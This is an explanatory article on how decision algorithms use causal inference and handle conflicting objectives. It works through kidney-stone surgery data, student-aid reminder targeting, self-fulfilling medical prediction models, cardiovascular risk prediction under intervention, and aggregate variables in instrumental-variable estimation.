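# How algorithms decide when causes are unclear and objectives conflict

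## What must an algorithm know to make a good decision?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to recommend or carry out actions. Hospitals use such programs to choose treatments, cities to time traffic lights, and employers to hire. The programs usually learn from records of past cases, and their designers often set them to maximize some number. The theory behind them comes from older fields: decision theory, which studies rational choice under uncertainty; causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions; and multi-objective optimization, which deals with competing goals.

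To make a good decision, an algorithm needs information about what each available action would cause and a standard for judging which results are better. Both are harder to provide than they seem, as a small medical example shows.

A surgeon can remove a kidney stone by open surgery, through a large incision, or by percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a narrow channel in the patient's back. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) presents the results of 700 such operations, which Charig and colleagues reported in 1986. Open surgery succeeded for 273 of 350 patients (78.0%) and keyhole surgery for 289 of 350 (82.6%). Suppose a hospital has these records and wants a program that recommends one of the two operations to each new patient. If removing the stone is all that matters, the program should probably recommend open surgery, even though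 keyhole surgery had the higher overall success rate.

### The parts of a decision problem

In the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, a decision-maker chooses among actions, such as the two operations. Each action can lead to several outcomes: the stone is gone, or it remains. Each outcome has a probability under each action, and a utility function gives each outcome a number, so that one can compare outcomes and average them. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

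EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. If a cleared stone counts as 1 and a remaining stone as 0, the expected utility of an operation is its chance of success. A policy covers all patients by assigning an action to each situation the program may meet, for example "keyhole surgery for stones under 2 cm, open surgery for the rest".

An algorithm needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walk with a 60% chance of rain. If a dry walk without an umbrella scores 10, a dry walk with one scores 5 and a soaking scores 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the scores change to 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, at 4.4 to 4. So a hospital that has only ranked its outcomes, from a clean recovery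 down to a failed operation with complications, still needs to score them.

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, points out that a decision-maker needs only a loss function (in effect a utility function with the sign reversed) and the probability distribution of the outcome under each action. In his example, a person with a headache is deciding whether to take two aspirins. That person needs to know how long the headache would probably last with and without the tablets, but not how aspirin works. These distributions are hard to learn from hospital records, because the records describe patients whose treatment somebody else had already chosen, and their outcomes may differ from what would happen if the decision-maker chose the same treatment.

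Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Pₐ(o). Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, while causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about. The two readings lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 90% of the time offers a person a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would refuse the open one. Refusing is good evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so only the evidential reading supports refusing. Work on causal inference uses the causal reading and has its own notation for it.

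### Observing and intervening

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes P(Y | X = x) as the distribution of the outcome Y among cases where X happened to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) as the distribution that would result from setting X to x. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and a causal effect is the difference in an outcome between two interventions. The hospital's 82.6% is the success rate among patients who happened to have keyhole surgery, but the hospital needs the rate it would see if every patient had that surgery.

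The two rates differ because of the size of the stones. Among patients with stones under 2 cm, open surgery succeeded in 81 of 87 cases (93.1%) and keyhole surgery in 234 of 270 (86.7%). Among patients with larger or multiple stones, the figures were 192 of 263 (73.0%) and 55 of 80 (68.8%). Open surgery did better in both groups but worse overall. Small stones are easier to remove by either method, and surgeons mostly used keyhole surgery on small stones and open surgery on large ones, so keyhole surgery's overall rate came mostly from easier cases. Stone size is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome.

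A causal graph shows this with arrows, each of which means that one variable directly influences another. The kidney-stone graph has three arrows: from size to operation, from size to success, and from operation to success. An intervention cuts every arrow that points into the variable it sets. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) notes that a randomized experiment creates this situation. When a coin toss determines the operation, stone size no longer influences which operation a patient gets.

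Without an experiment, one can imitate the cut by arithmetic. Take the success rate of each operation within each size group, and weight the groups by their share of all 700 patients:

P(success | do(operation)) = Σ P(success | operation, size) · P(size)

Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%. Weighting each operation's success rates by this mix gives 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0, or about 83.3%, for open surgery and 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8, or about 77.9%, for keyhole surgery. The raw comparison used different weights for each operation, since 77% of the keyhole patients had small stones and only 25% of the open-surgery patients did. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the same data this way and also gets the reversal.

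Stone size must be the only confounder for this to work. If surgeons also steered frail patients towards one of the operations, and frailty affects success, the reweighted figures are wrong too. An observed association can also mislead for reasons other than confounding. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) discusses a finding that teenagers who text heavily tend to be "shallow". Newspapers took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but shallow teenagers may simply like texting more. Identification means showing that one can compute a causal effect from the available kind of data under stated assumptions, and it has its own theory.

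A patient has one potential outcome under open surgery and another under keyhole surgery, and the effect for that patient is the difference between them. Only the outcome of the operation performed can be observed, so nobody can check the effect for an individual patient. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. The first is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials, which is sometimes reasonable, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off and watches the lamp. This doesn't work for a kidney, because the first operation changes it. The second is to estimate an average effect over many patients, some of whom had one treatment and some the other. Both approaches rely on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

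The average must also apply to the new patient. Dawid's condition for this is exchangeability, which means the decision-maker has no reason to distinguish the new case from the recorded ones. A hospital using records from the 1980s would have several reasons to distinguish today's patients from those in the records.

### More than one objective

An objective is a quantity that a decision is meant to increase or decrease. So far the only objective has been the share of stones removed, but patients also care about complications. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment*, pooled published comparisons of keyhole and open surgery for staghorn stones, which are large and branched. Keyhole surgery caused fewer complications but left fewer patients free of stones immediately after the operation (odds ratio 0.29). By the final count,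 the difference in stone-free rates was not significant. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use medical treatment, with its side effects, as one of their first examples of an inherently multi-objective decision.

The table scores four options on both objectives. The clearance figures for the two prompt operations are the reweighted rates from above; all the other numbers are invented for illustration.

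| Option | Stone cleared (%) | No complications (%) | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 83 | 70 | yes |
| Keyhole surgery | 78 | 85 | yes |
| Keyhole surgery after a long wait | 72 | 80 | no |
| No operation | 10 | 100 | yes |

An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Keyhole surgery after a long wait is not Pareto-optimal, because prompt keyhole surgery is better on both objectives. But this is a weak test. Even doing nothing passes it, although nine in ten stones would remain in place.

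The Pareto front is the set of outcomes of all Pareto-optimal options, here the pairs (83, 70), (78, 85) and (10, 100). *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses "front" for the outcomes and calls the options themselves the Pareto set, but Hayes and colleagues define the front as a set of policies.

Scalarization combines several objectives into one number, for example by a weighted sum. Changing only the weights can change which option scores higher. With equal weights, keyhole surgery scores 81.5 and open surgery 76.5. With 80% of the weight on clearing the stone, open surgery scores 80.4 and keyhole surgery 79.4. Whether several objectives can always be combined into one number is disputed.

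Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice one could have made knowing the truth. Suppose the reweighted rates are correct and only clearance matters. A hospital that trusted the raw rates and recommended keyhole surgery would have a regret of 5.4 percentage points, or roughly one more failed operation for every 19 patients. For a patient who weighs both objectives equally, the same recommendation has no regret, based on the table's figures.

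### From the question to the estimate

In *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Computational Science*, Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues arrange the causal part of the problem as a chain that starts with the causal estimand, the effect that the decision-maker wants to know. An estimand is a precise definition of a target quantity. According to *Risk-based decision making* (2023), it should specify the moment of the decision, the options open at that moment, and the outcome together with the time at which it counts. For the hospital, the causal estimand might be the difference between the share of patients who would be free of stones after three months if all had open surgery and the share if all had keyhole surgery.

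The next quantity is the statistical estimand, which one could in principle calculate from observed data, such as the size-weighted difference in success rates. The model estimate is the number calculated from the actual records, 5.4 points.

Causal assumptions link the causal estimand to the statistical one. Kern and colleagues list the usual ones: no hidden confounders, some chance of each action for every kind of patient, and no influence of one patient's treatment on another's outcome. If they hold, the effect is identifiable. The next step is to estimate the statistical estimand from data, and the paper uses "estimatability" to mean whether a finite and noisy sample can do this accurately enough. The kidney-stone records give an imprecise estimate. Only 80 patients with large stones had the keyhole operation, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for the 5.4 points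 of about −1 to 12. More patients would narrow that interval but wouldn't correct for a hidden confounder, which is why Kern and colleagues insist on settling identifiability first.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that a good decision does not need accurate effect estimates, since the task is to pick the better action for each individual. That holds here, where an estimate of 2 points, or of 15, would lead to the same recommendation as 5.4. But the raw comparison got the sign wrong, and that was a causal mistake. The size of the effect also matters once there is a second objective, because somebody has to weigh the extra stones cleared against the extra complications.

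The chain can fail at different steps. If the variables are badly chosen, the causal estimand itself is defective. For example, if "keyhole surgery" in the records covers two techniques with different success rates, it is an aggregate variable, and do(X = keyhole) has no single effect until someone specifies which technique the surgeon will use. Kern and colleagues have no separate category for this problem. They are mainly concerned with effects that stay unknown because the causal estimand cannot be expressed as a statistical one, as would happen if surgeons had judged frailty by eye and not recorded it.

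A mistake in the objectives is an error in the utility function, not in the estimates. A program that perfectly estimated the effects of both operations would still serve a patient badly if it maximized clearance and the patient mostly feared complications. Kern and colleagues discuss conflicting objectives only briefly, giving the example of drugs that must be both effective and safe, and call for methods that can handle such conflicts.

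In their view, how much causal reasoning a designer needs to do depends on the stakes. They consider a causal approach generally mandatory where decisions directly affect safety, health or legal outcomes, as in medical treatment or the navigation of autonomous vehicles. In such cases, unverifiable assumptions should count as a "red flag" against using the system. For music recommendations or personalized marketing offers, where errors do little harm, they consider causal reasoning helpful but not strictly necessary, though they note that Spotify uses it widely for business reasons. They accept that models built without causal reasoning sometimes perform well, and would treat those models as heuristics.

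Causal claims can do harm when the assumptions behind them are pure speculation. A firm that wrongly believes it has accounted for seasonal trends and customer motivation may credit a promotion with sales that would have happened anyway, and trust the result more because it is labeled "causal".

The paper is a short comment that argues for these boundaries without measuring how often real systems fail for causal reasons. The boundaries also overlap awkwardly. In medicine, for example, the stakes are high and the assumptions often can't be verified, so the paper advises caution about using the system. But a patient's stone still requires a decision, and a surgeon who makes it without the system relies on beliefs about the same unknown effects. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that leaving assumptions unstated does not remove them. Their recommendations for further research include partial identification,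 which uses data and assumptions to narrow an effect to a range of possible values.

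## Why can an accurate prediction lead to a bad decision?

Many systems in use predict what will happen to each person without estimating how an action would change it. Someone then acts on the people with the worst predictions, or sometimes the best. A college may offer advising to the students most likely to drop out, and a doctor may prescribe statins to the patients most likely to have a heart attack. Developers can build such a model from ordinary records, without an experiment, and check its predictions against what later happened. But a person's risk is different from how much an action would help them, so a model that predicts risk accurately can still lead to bad decisions.

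### Risk and benefit

Write Y(0) and Y(1) for a person's potential outcomes without and with the action, scored so that higher is better. For people with characteristics x, a prediction of what happens without the action is an estimate of

f(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x]

The average effect of the action on the same people is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. If the action costs the same for everyone and the budget covers only some people, the most good comes from choosing those with the highest τ(x). Choosing those with the lowest f(x) picks the same people only if the action helps most where the outlook is worst.

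An accurate prediction of who is at risk can lead to a bad decision because people at equal risk may not benefit equally from the same intervention. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares two students who are both likely to drop out of school, one because of poor grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Their predicted risk could be identical, but a dropout prevention program would do much less for the student who is moving. Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict individuals' futures by machine learning and base decisions about them on the predictions. They consider such systems illegitimate unless the developers can show otherwise. One of their seven objections is that good predictions may not lead to good interventions, and another is that the predicted quantity may be a poor measure of the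 one that matters.

Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for every objection in each of eight systems, including tools for pre-trial detention, child welfare and hiring. Some of this evidence is argument about how a system could go wrong. For example, they reason that hiring the people with the highest predicted sales could lower a company's total sales if those people treat customers and coworkers badly. The evidence on courts is firmer. Pre-trial tools predict which defendants will fail to appear, which suggests detaining them, but a study that Wang and colleagues cite found that simple reminders reduce missed court dates.

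The records often don't even show f(x), because many of the people in them received treatment. In another of their examples, an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission rated asthma patients as low risk. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care lowered their risk. The prediction was right for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

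### The student-aid experiment

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid (FAFSA) every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioral-science organization ideas42 tested whether reminders would get more community-college students to renew by the June 30 priority deadline. The test included students who had not yet renewed in February. The control group got the college's usual emails. The treatment group also got additional emails and texts, some of which told students that their status was "not renewed" or where to get free help.

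The 2017 trial had 25,167 students, half of them in the treatment group. The reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43%, an effect of 6.4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.6. The 2018 trial had 40,638 students, 86% of them in the treatment group. The reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%, an effect of 12.1 points with a standard error of 0.7.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked which students a college should remind if it could remind only some of them. They first estimated τ(x) with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each of the 3,000 trees is grown on a random sample of students, which it splits repeatedly by characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned. A causal tree chooses the splits that make the estimated effect of the reminders differ most between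 groups, whereas an ordinary prediction tree chooses those that best separate students who file from students who don't. To estimate the effect for one student, the method gives more weight to students who land in the same group more often, then subtracts the weighted filing rate of those who weren't reminded from that of those who were. For 2017 the estimates ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points, with no sign that reminders made anyone less likely to file.

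Athey and colleagues then compared several rules for choosing which students to remind. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate the filing rate under any rule by combining treated students the rule would remind with untreated students it would not. They used the 2017 trial, which had a large control group, and tested each rule on students whose data had not been used to create it. The table shows how much of the benefit of reminding everyone each rule would keep if the college reminded half the students.

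| Students who get reminders first | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted filing | under a third |
| Random half | half |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| Intermediate predicted filing, chosen by a simple causal model | about 75% (67–84%) |

Starting with the students least likely to file did worse than choosing at random, even though those students had the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues think a text message was unlikely to change these students' minds. Some had already dropped out, and the reminders had smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled. Starting with the students *most* likely to file worked well. When the college could remind a large share of students, this approach even beat the causal forest, though not the simple causal model.

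So a college that guessed the right direction could have relied on prediction alone. But before the experiment both directions were plausible, and the college could not have learned which was right from a model that predicts who files without reminders.

Reminders are cheap and apparently harmless, so better targeting would mainly reduce the number of useless messages. A college might accept a smaller total benefit because it cares more about helping students with poor prospects, but it would still need to know whether reminders help those students.

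### Why the simpler causal model won

The causal forest estimated the right quantity, but its estimates were noisy. Suppose it compares 250 treated and 250 untreated students, about 40% of whom file. The standard error of the difference in filing rates is then about 4 percentage points, almost as large as the differences in effect that the forest has to detect. Athey and colleagues estimated the effect for each student using information from before the semester, then sorted the students into quarters by estimated effect. The quarter with the highest estimates had a slightly smaller measured effect than the quarter below it.

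Predicting who files without a reminder is much easier than estimating effects, because every untreated student shows the answer directly. Athey and colleagues therefore built hybrids, which combine a flexible prediction of filing with a simple model of the effect. The simplest has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βt

where p is the chance of filing, α(x) comes from the prediction without reminders, and t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest. Every student gets the same β, but on this scale the same push moves people near the middle further than people at the ends. With an illustrative β of 0.25, a student with a 50% chance of filing gains about 6 points, while students at 5% and 95% gain only about 1 point each.

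This restriction makes the estimates less noisy but relies on an assumption that might be wrong. The assumption fitted the 2017 data well. A second hybrid also uses the causal forest's estimates, giving them less weight when they are unreliable. On the 2017 data, it did about as well as the simple hybrid or slightly worse, and better than the forest throughout. In simulations, the simple hybrid did well when effects varied little, the forest did best when they varied strongly, and the second hybrid came close to whichever was better. Halving the sample worsened the forest's relative performance when effects varied little. The right method therefore depends on how much data there is and how much people's responses differ, which a designer may not know in advance.

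### Predictions that make themselves true

A bad ranking in the student-aid case would only have wasted reminders, but in medicine it can take an effective treatment away from patients, and the model may then score better on the usual checks than it did before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical center that wants to reduce the use of palliative radiotherapy in end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and so reserves it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook than those with slow-growing tumors, but they respond better to radiation.

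In an invented example, the center has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones, and has always treated everyone with radiation. Six-month survival is 70% for slow tumors, with or without treatment. For fast tumors it is 50% with treatment and 20% without. A model trained on the center's records correctly predicts 70% survival for slow tumors and 50% for fast ones. If the center now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, it treats all the patients with slow tumors, who don't benefit from radiation, and none of those with fast tumors. The number of survivors falls from 120 to 90, or from 60% to 45% of patients.

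A common check on such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors with the lower one.

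- Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumors and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones. The AUC is (0.583 + 0.625) / 2, or about 0.60.
- After the change, 70 of the 90 survivors had slow tumors and 80 of the 110 patients who died had fast ones. The AUC is (0.778 + 0.727) / 2, or about 0.75.

The model seems to have improved because the new policy widened the difference between the two groups. If the center had treated only the fast tumors, survival and the AUC would both have stayed at 0.60, with half as many treatments.

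van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They prove that when a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of the predicted outcome, a rule that treats people with high predictions is always self-fulfilling. The rule either adds treatment for the group that was already ahead or removes it from the group that was behind, and both widen the gap. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on the old records. In their numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

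A good policy can make the model that guides it look less accurate. Suppose two equal groups have heart-attack risks of 30% and 10%, and a model leads doctors to treat the first group, which halves its risk. The average risk falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, drops from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because its AUC fell, it would end a policy that was preventing heart attacks.

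The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom the model selects and what doctors did before, as van Amsterdam and colleagues work out for a simple setting:

| Patients selected for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outlook | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Good outlook | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| High risk | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
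| High risk | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 50%, half survive. This check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumors, but only 20% survive after the change. However, a model that stays calibrated isn't necessarily a success.

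Let π₀(x) be 1 if the old policy treated patients of type x and 0 if it didn't, and let π₁(x) be the same for the new policy. The change in their chance of the outcome is

(π₁(x) − π₀(x)) · τ(x)

that is, the change in treatment times the effect of treatment. If the model was calibrated before deployment and is still calibrated afterwards, this change must be zero for every type of patient. Either doctors treat them as before, or the treatment makes no difference to them. So a model that passes both checks has changed nothing about the outcome it predicts.

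Such a model can still improve treatment decisions, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusion that it is useless for them is a little too strong. Suppose the center uses the same records to predict death instead of survival, and treats only patients with a risk above 0.4. It then treats only the patients with fast tumors. Survival doesn't change and the model stays calibrated, but the 100 patients with slow tumors avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

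Retraining the model can also hide the harm. If the center notices that the prediction for fast tumors is wrong and retrains the model on the new records, the prediction becomes 0.2. The model is now calibrated, but patients with fast tumors still go without treatment.

The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. With more characteristics, many kinds of patients can share a prediction, and harm to some could cancel out benefit to others. The paper shows that harmful self-fulfilling models can arise under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't measure how often hospitals use them. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

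According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring such software mostly concerns predictive performance. They would rather hospitals tracked changes in treatment and patient outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is not enough, since other things change over the same period. The best test, in their view, is a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

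### When is a prediction enough?

Some decisions require only a prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast a policymaker who is considering a rain dance to end a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that problems like the umbrella decision are an important class in public policy, and that machine learning suits them well because it is designed to predict accurately.

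The difference is easy to see in terms of expected utility. Let u(a, Y) be the utility of taking action a when the predicted quantity turns out to be Y. The gain from acting is

E[u(1, Y(1))] − E[u(0, Y(0))]

If the action doesn't alter Y, then Y(1) and Y(0) are the same, and the distribution of Y alone is enough to calculate the gain. With the first set of scores in the earlier walk example, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. The scores already include the causal knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry, but nobody needs a study to establish that.

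Few decisions about people can be made from a single prediction. In their main example, hip and knee replacement, Kleinberg and colleagues predict which patients will die between one and twelve months after surgery. They reason that these patients gain too little from a new joint to justify the operation. Wang and colleagues object that this treats everyone with the same risk of death as benefiting equally, even though survivors may have severe complications and recovery times differ. In Kleinberg and colleagues' own figures, replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues say their objection is weaker if a hospital reallocates only the riskiest 1% of operations.

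Wang and colleagues also say they found no problem in their analysis where one could identify the best intervention without causal modeling. They studied only decisions about particular individuals. They deliberately left out systems such as traffic prediction, where the umbrella argument works better because a driver who changes route in response to a forecast has almost no effect on traffic. If very many drivers follow the same forecast, their combined effect is no longer negligible.

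Athey and colleagues report that Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) compared targeting by predicted outcomes with targeting by estimated effects, both in theory and on data, and found that predicted outcomes can work better when the effect estimates are noisy. A predicted outcome doesn't measure the effect, but if it is precise and closely related to the effect, it may rank people better than a poor estimate of the effect would. The success of choosing likely filers in the student-aid data is consistent with this. But the relationship has to run in the direction the designer assumes. In a study by Ascarza (2018), which Athey and colleagues also cite, a company would have done considerably worse by aiming a retention program at the customers most likely to leave than by using estimated effects.

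### Predicting the outcome of each option

A doctor and patient may want to know not only the effect of a treatment but also how likely a heart attack is if the patient takes a drug, changes diet or does nothing. Methods for prediction under intervention give a separate prediction for each option. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for cardiovascular disease, developed with the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom.

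Jane is an invented 65-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary prediction model puts her ten-year risk at 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she doesn't, as though the drugs were harmful. The model is well calibrated and ranks patients well, scoring 0.87 on a measure similar to the AUC. It probably gets the drugs' effect backwards because doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk, and the model's other variables only partly account for this.

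An existing remedy is to fix the drugs' effect at the value found in randomized trials and estimate the rest of the model from the records. Jane's risk is then 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without. But when she returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the same model gives 11.05% and 14.96%, because it counts the drugs' benefit twice, once for taking them and again for the lower blood pressure they produced. Using her blood pressure from before the treatment avoids this, but it becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors.

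Sperrin and colleagues therefore split the model in two. The first part is an ordinary prediction of Jane's risk if she continues as she is, which comes to 16.88%. The second part adjusts that figure for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index since her first visit, using causal effects from published reviews and a causal graph of how these factors influence each other. For example, each point of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard, the rate at which cardiovascular disease occurs, by 1.025. A drop of 20 points multiplies it by 1.025⁻²⁰, or about 0.61, and the ten-year risk becomes

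1 − (1 − 0.1688)^0.61 ≈ 0.107

which agrees closely with the 10.74% that the paper reports. Statins would bring her risk to 12.64%, and bringing all three risk factors to healthy levels would bring it to 6.22%. At later visits the model measures every change from the first visit, so it doesn't count a benefit twice.

The results depend on the causal knowledge put into the model. The published effects must apply to these patients, and the graph must include every important path from a treatment to the disease. Two treatments that lower blood pressure equally must also reduce risk equally through that route. For their main tests, Sperrin and colleagues used the same causal effects they had built into the model to construct the outcomes patients would have had under a different treatment. Good calibration in those tests shows that the predictions fit if those effects are right, but it can't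 show whether they are.

They also tried a check that doesn't rely on those effects. It follows only patients who kept to one treatment strategy and reweights them to represent everyone. The model appeared miscalibrated on this check, but the check was unreliable. A few patients received most of the weight, and the estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction, which suggests confounding that the records don't capture.

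## What goes wrong when the causal variables are badly chosen?

Any claim about the effect of changing a measured quantity assumes that it doesn't matter how the quantity is changed. Sperrin and colleagues' model for heart patients makes this assumption. It often fails for an aggregate variable, because the variable's components may have different effects. An algorithm can then recommend a harmful action even with good data and a precise estimate of the effect.

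### Two diets with the same total

Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was important in determining the risk of heart disease. To test this, they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) retells this history, which Spirtes and Scheines used in 2004 as an example of an ambiguous manipulation.

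Total cholesterol here is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Rubenstein and colleagues report a consensus that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. So do(total cholesterol = 210) has no single effect until someone specifies how to reach 210. This would be true even if HDL gave no protection, because LDL and HDL would still have different effects.

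Confounding did not cause this conflict. Even a perfectly randomized trial measures the effect of the diet the patients ate, and a different diet with the same total can have a different effect.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses invented numbers for this example. Each unit of LDL adds 2 to a heart-disease score, and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. The table applies these numbers to several ways of raising total cholesterol by one unit.

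| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in heart-disease score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +2 |
| +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +2 | −1 | +5 |

Because one component can fall while the other rises, the effect of "one more unit" could be any number at all.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes a rule for dividing a change in the total among the components, which researchers usually leave unstated. For the effect to have its usual meaning in a linear model, they require that under this rule the intervention sets the components from outside, the components still add up to the stated total, and an extra unit has the same effect at every starting level.

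### What an instrument measures

Tsao and colleagues study aggregates in instrumental variable estimation, a common way to estimate an effect without an experiment when a confounder is missing from the data. An instrument is a variable that is associated with the treatment, unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, Rashad (2006) used restaurant meal prices as an instrument to estimate the effect of calorie intake on body mass index, and Angrist and Krueger (1991) used people's quarter of birth to estimate the effect of education on wages. Both treatments are aggregates, since calories come from different foods and a year of education can involve very different kinds of learning.

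In the linear case, the method divides the change in the outcome associated with the instrument by the associated change in the treatment. If a price rise were associated with eating 100 fewer calories a day and a body mass index 0.5 points lower, the estimate would be 0.005 points per daily calorie.

Now suppose that the treatment is a weighted sum of components, A = Σ αⱼAⱼ, and that the researcher sees only the total. The symbols are:

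- αⱼ is the weight of component j in the total.
- βⱼ is the effect of one unit of component j on the outcome.
- δⱼ is the change in component j when the instrument rises by one unit.
- dⱼ is the change in component j when an actual policy raises the total by one unit.

A one-unit rise in the instrument changes the outcome by Σ βⱼδⱼ and the total by Σ αⱼδⱼ. The method therefore gives

estimate = Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

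whereas the effect of the policy is

effect = Σ βⱼdⱼ, with Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1

The condition on the right requires the policy's changes to the components to add up to one unit of the total. The estimate depends on how the *instrument* changes the components, while the effect depends on how the *policy* changes them.

For cholesterol, both weights are 1, and the effects are +2 for LDL and −1 for HDL. Suppose the instrument is a genetic variant that raises LDL by 0.8 and HDL by 0.2. The estimate is

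(2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = +1.4

An analyst would conclude that total cholesterol is harmful and recommend lowering it. But suppose the available drug changes LDL by only 0.2 for each unit of the total, and HDL by 0.8. The effect of raising the total in this way is

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.4

so each unit by which the drug *lowers* the total makes the heart-disease score 0.4 worse. The recommendation has the wrong sign. More patients would only bring the analyst closer to 1.4, which is the right answer for a different intervention.

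### When the estimate is right

Tsao and colleagues describe two main conditions under which the estimate equals the effect. One is proportional aggregation, where each component's effect is the same multiple of its weight, so βⱼ = ταⱼ for a single number τ. If the weights are equal, all components have the same effect, so it doesn't matter which ones the policy changes. LDL and HDL clearly fail this condition. For education, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school.

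The other condition is an instrument-tuned intervention, in which the policy moves the components in the same proportions as the instrument:

dⱼ = δⱼ / Σ αₗδₗ

In the example, the drug would have to change LDL by 0.8 and HDL by 0.2 for each unit of the total. Tsao and colleagues call this contrived because a policymaker who sees only totals would need an extraordinary coincidence to achieve it. Without one, the policymaker would need to know in detail how the instrument affects each component.

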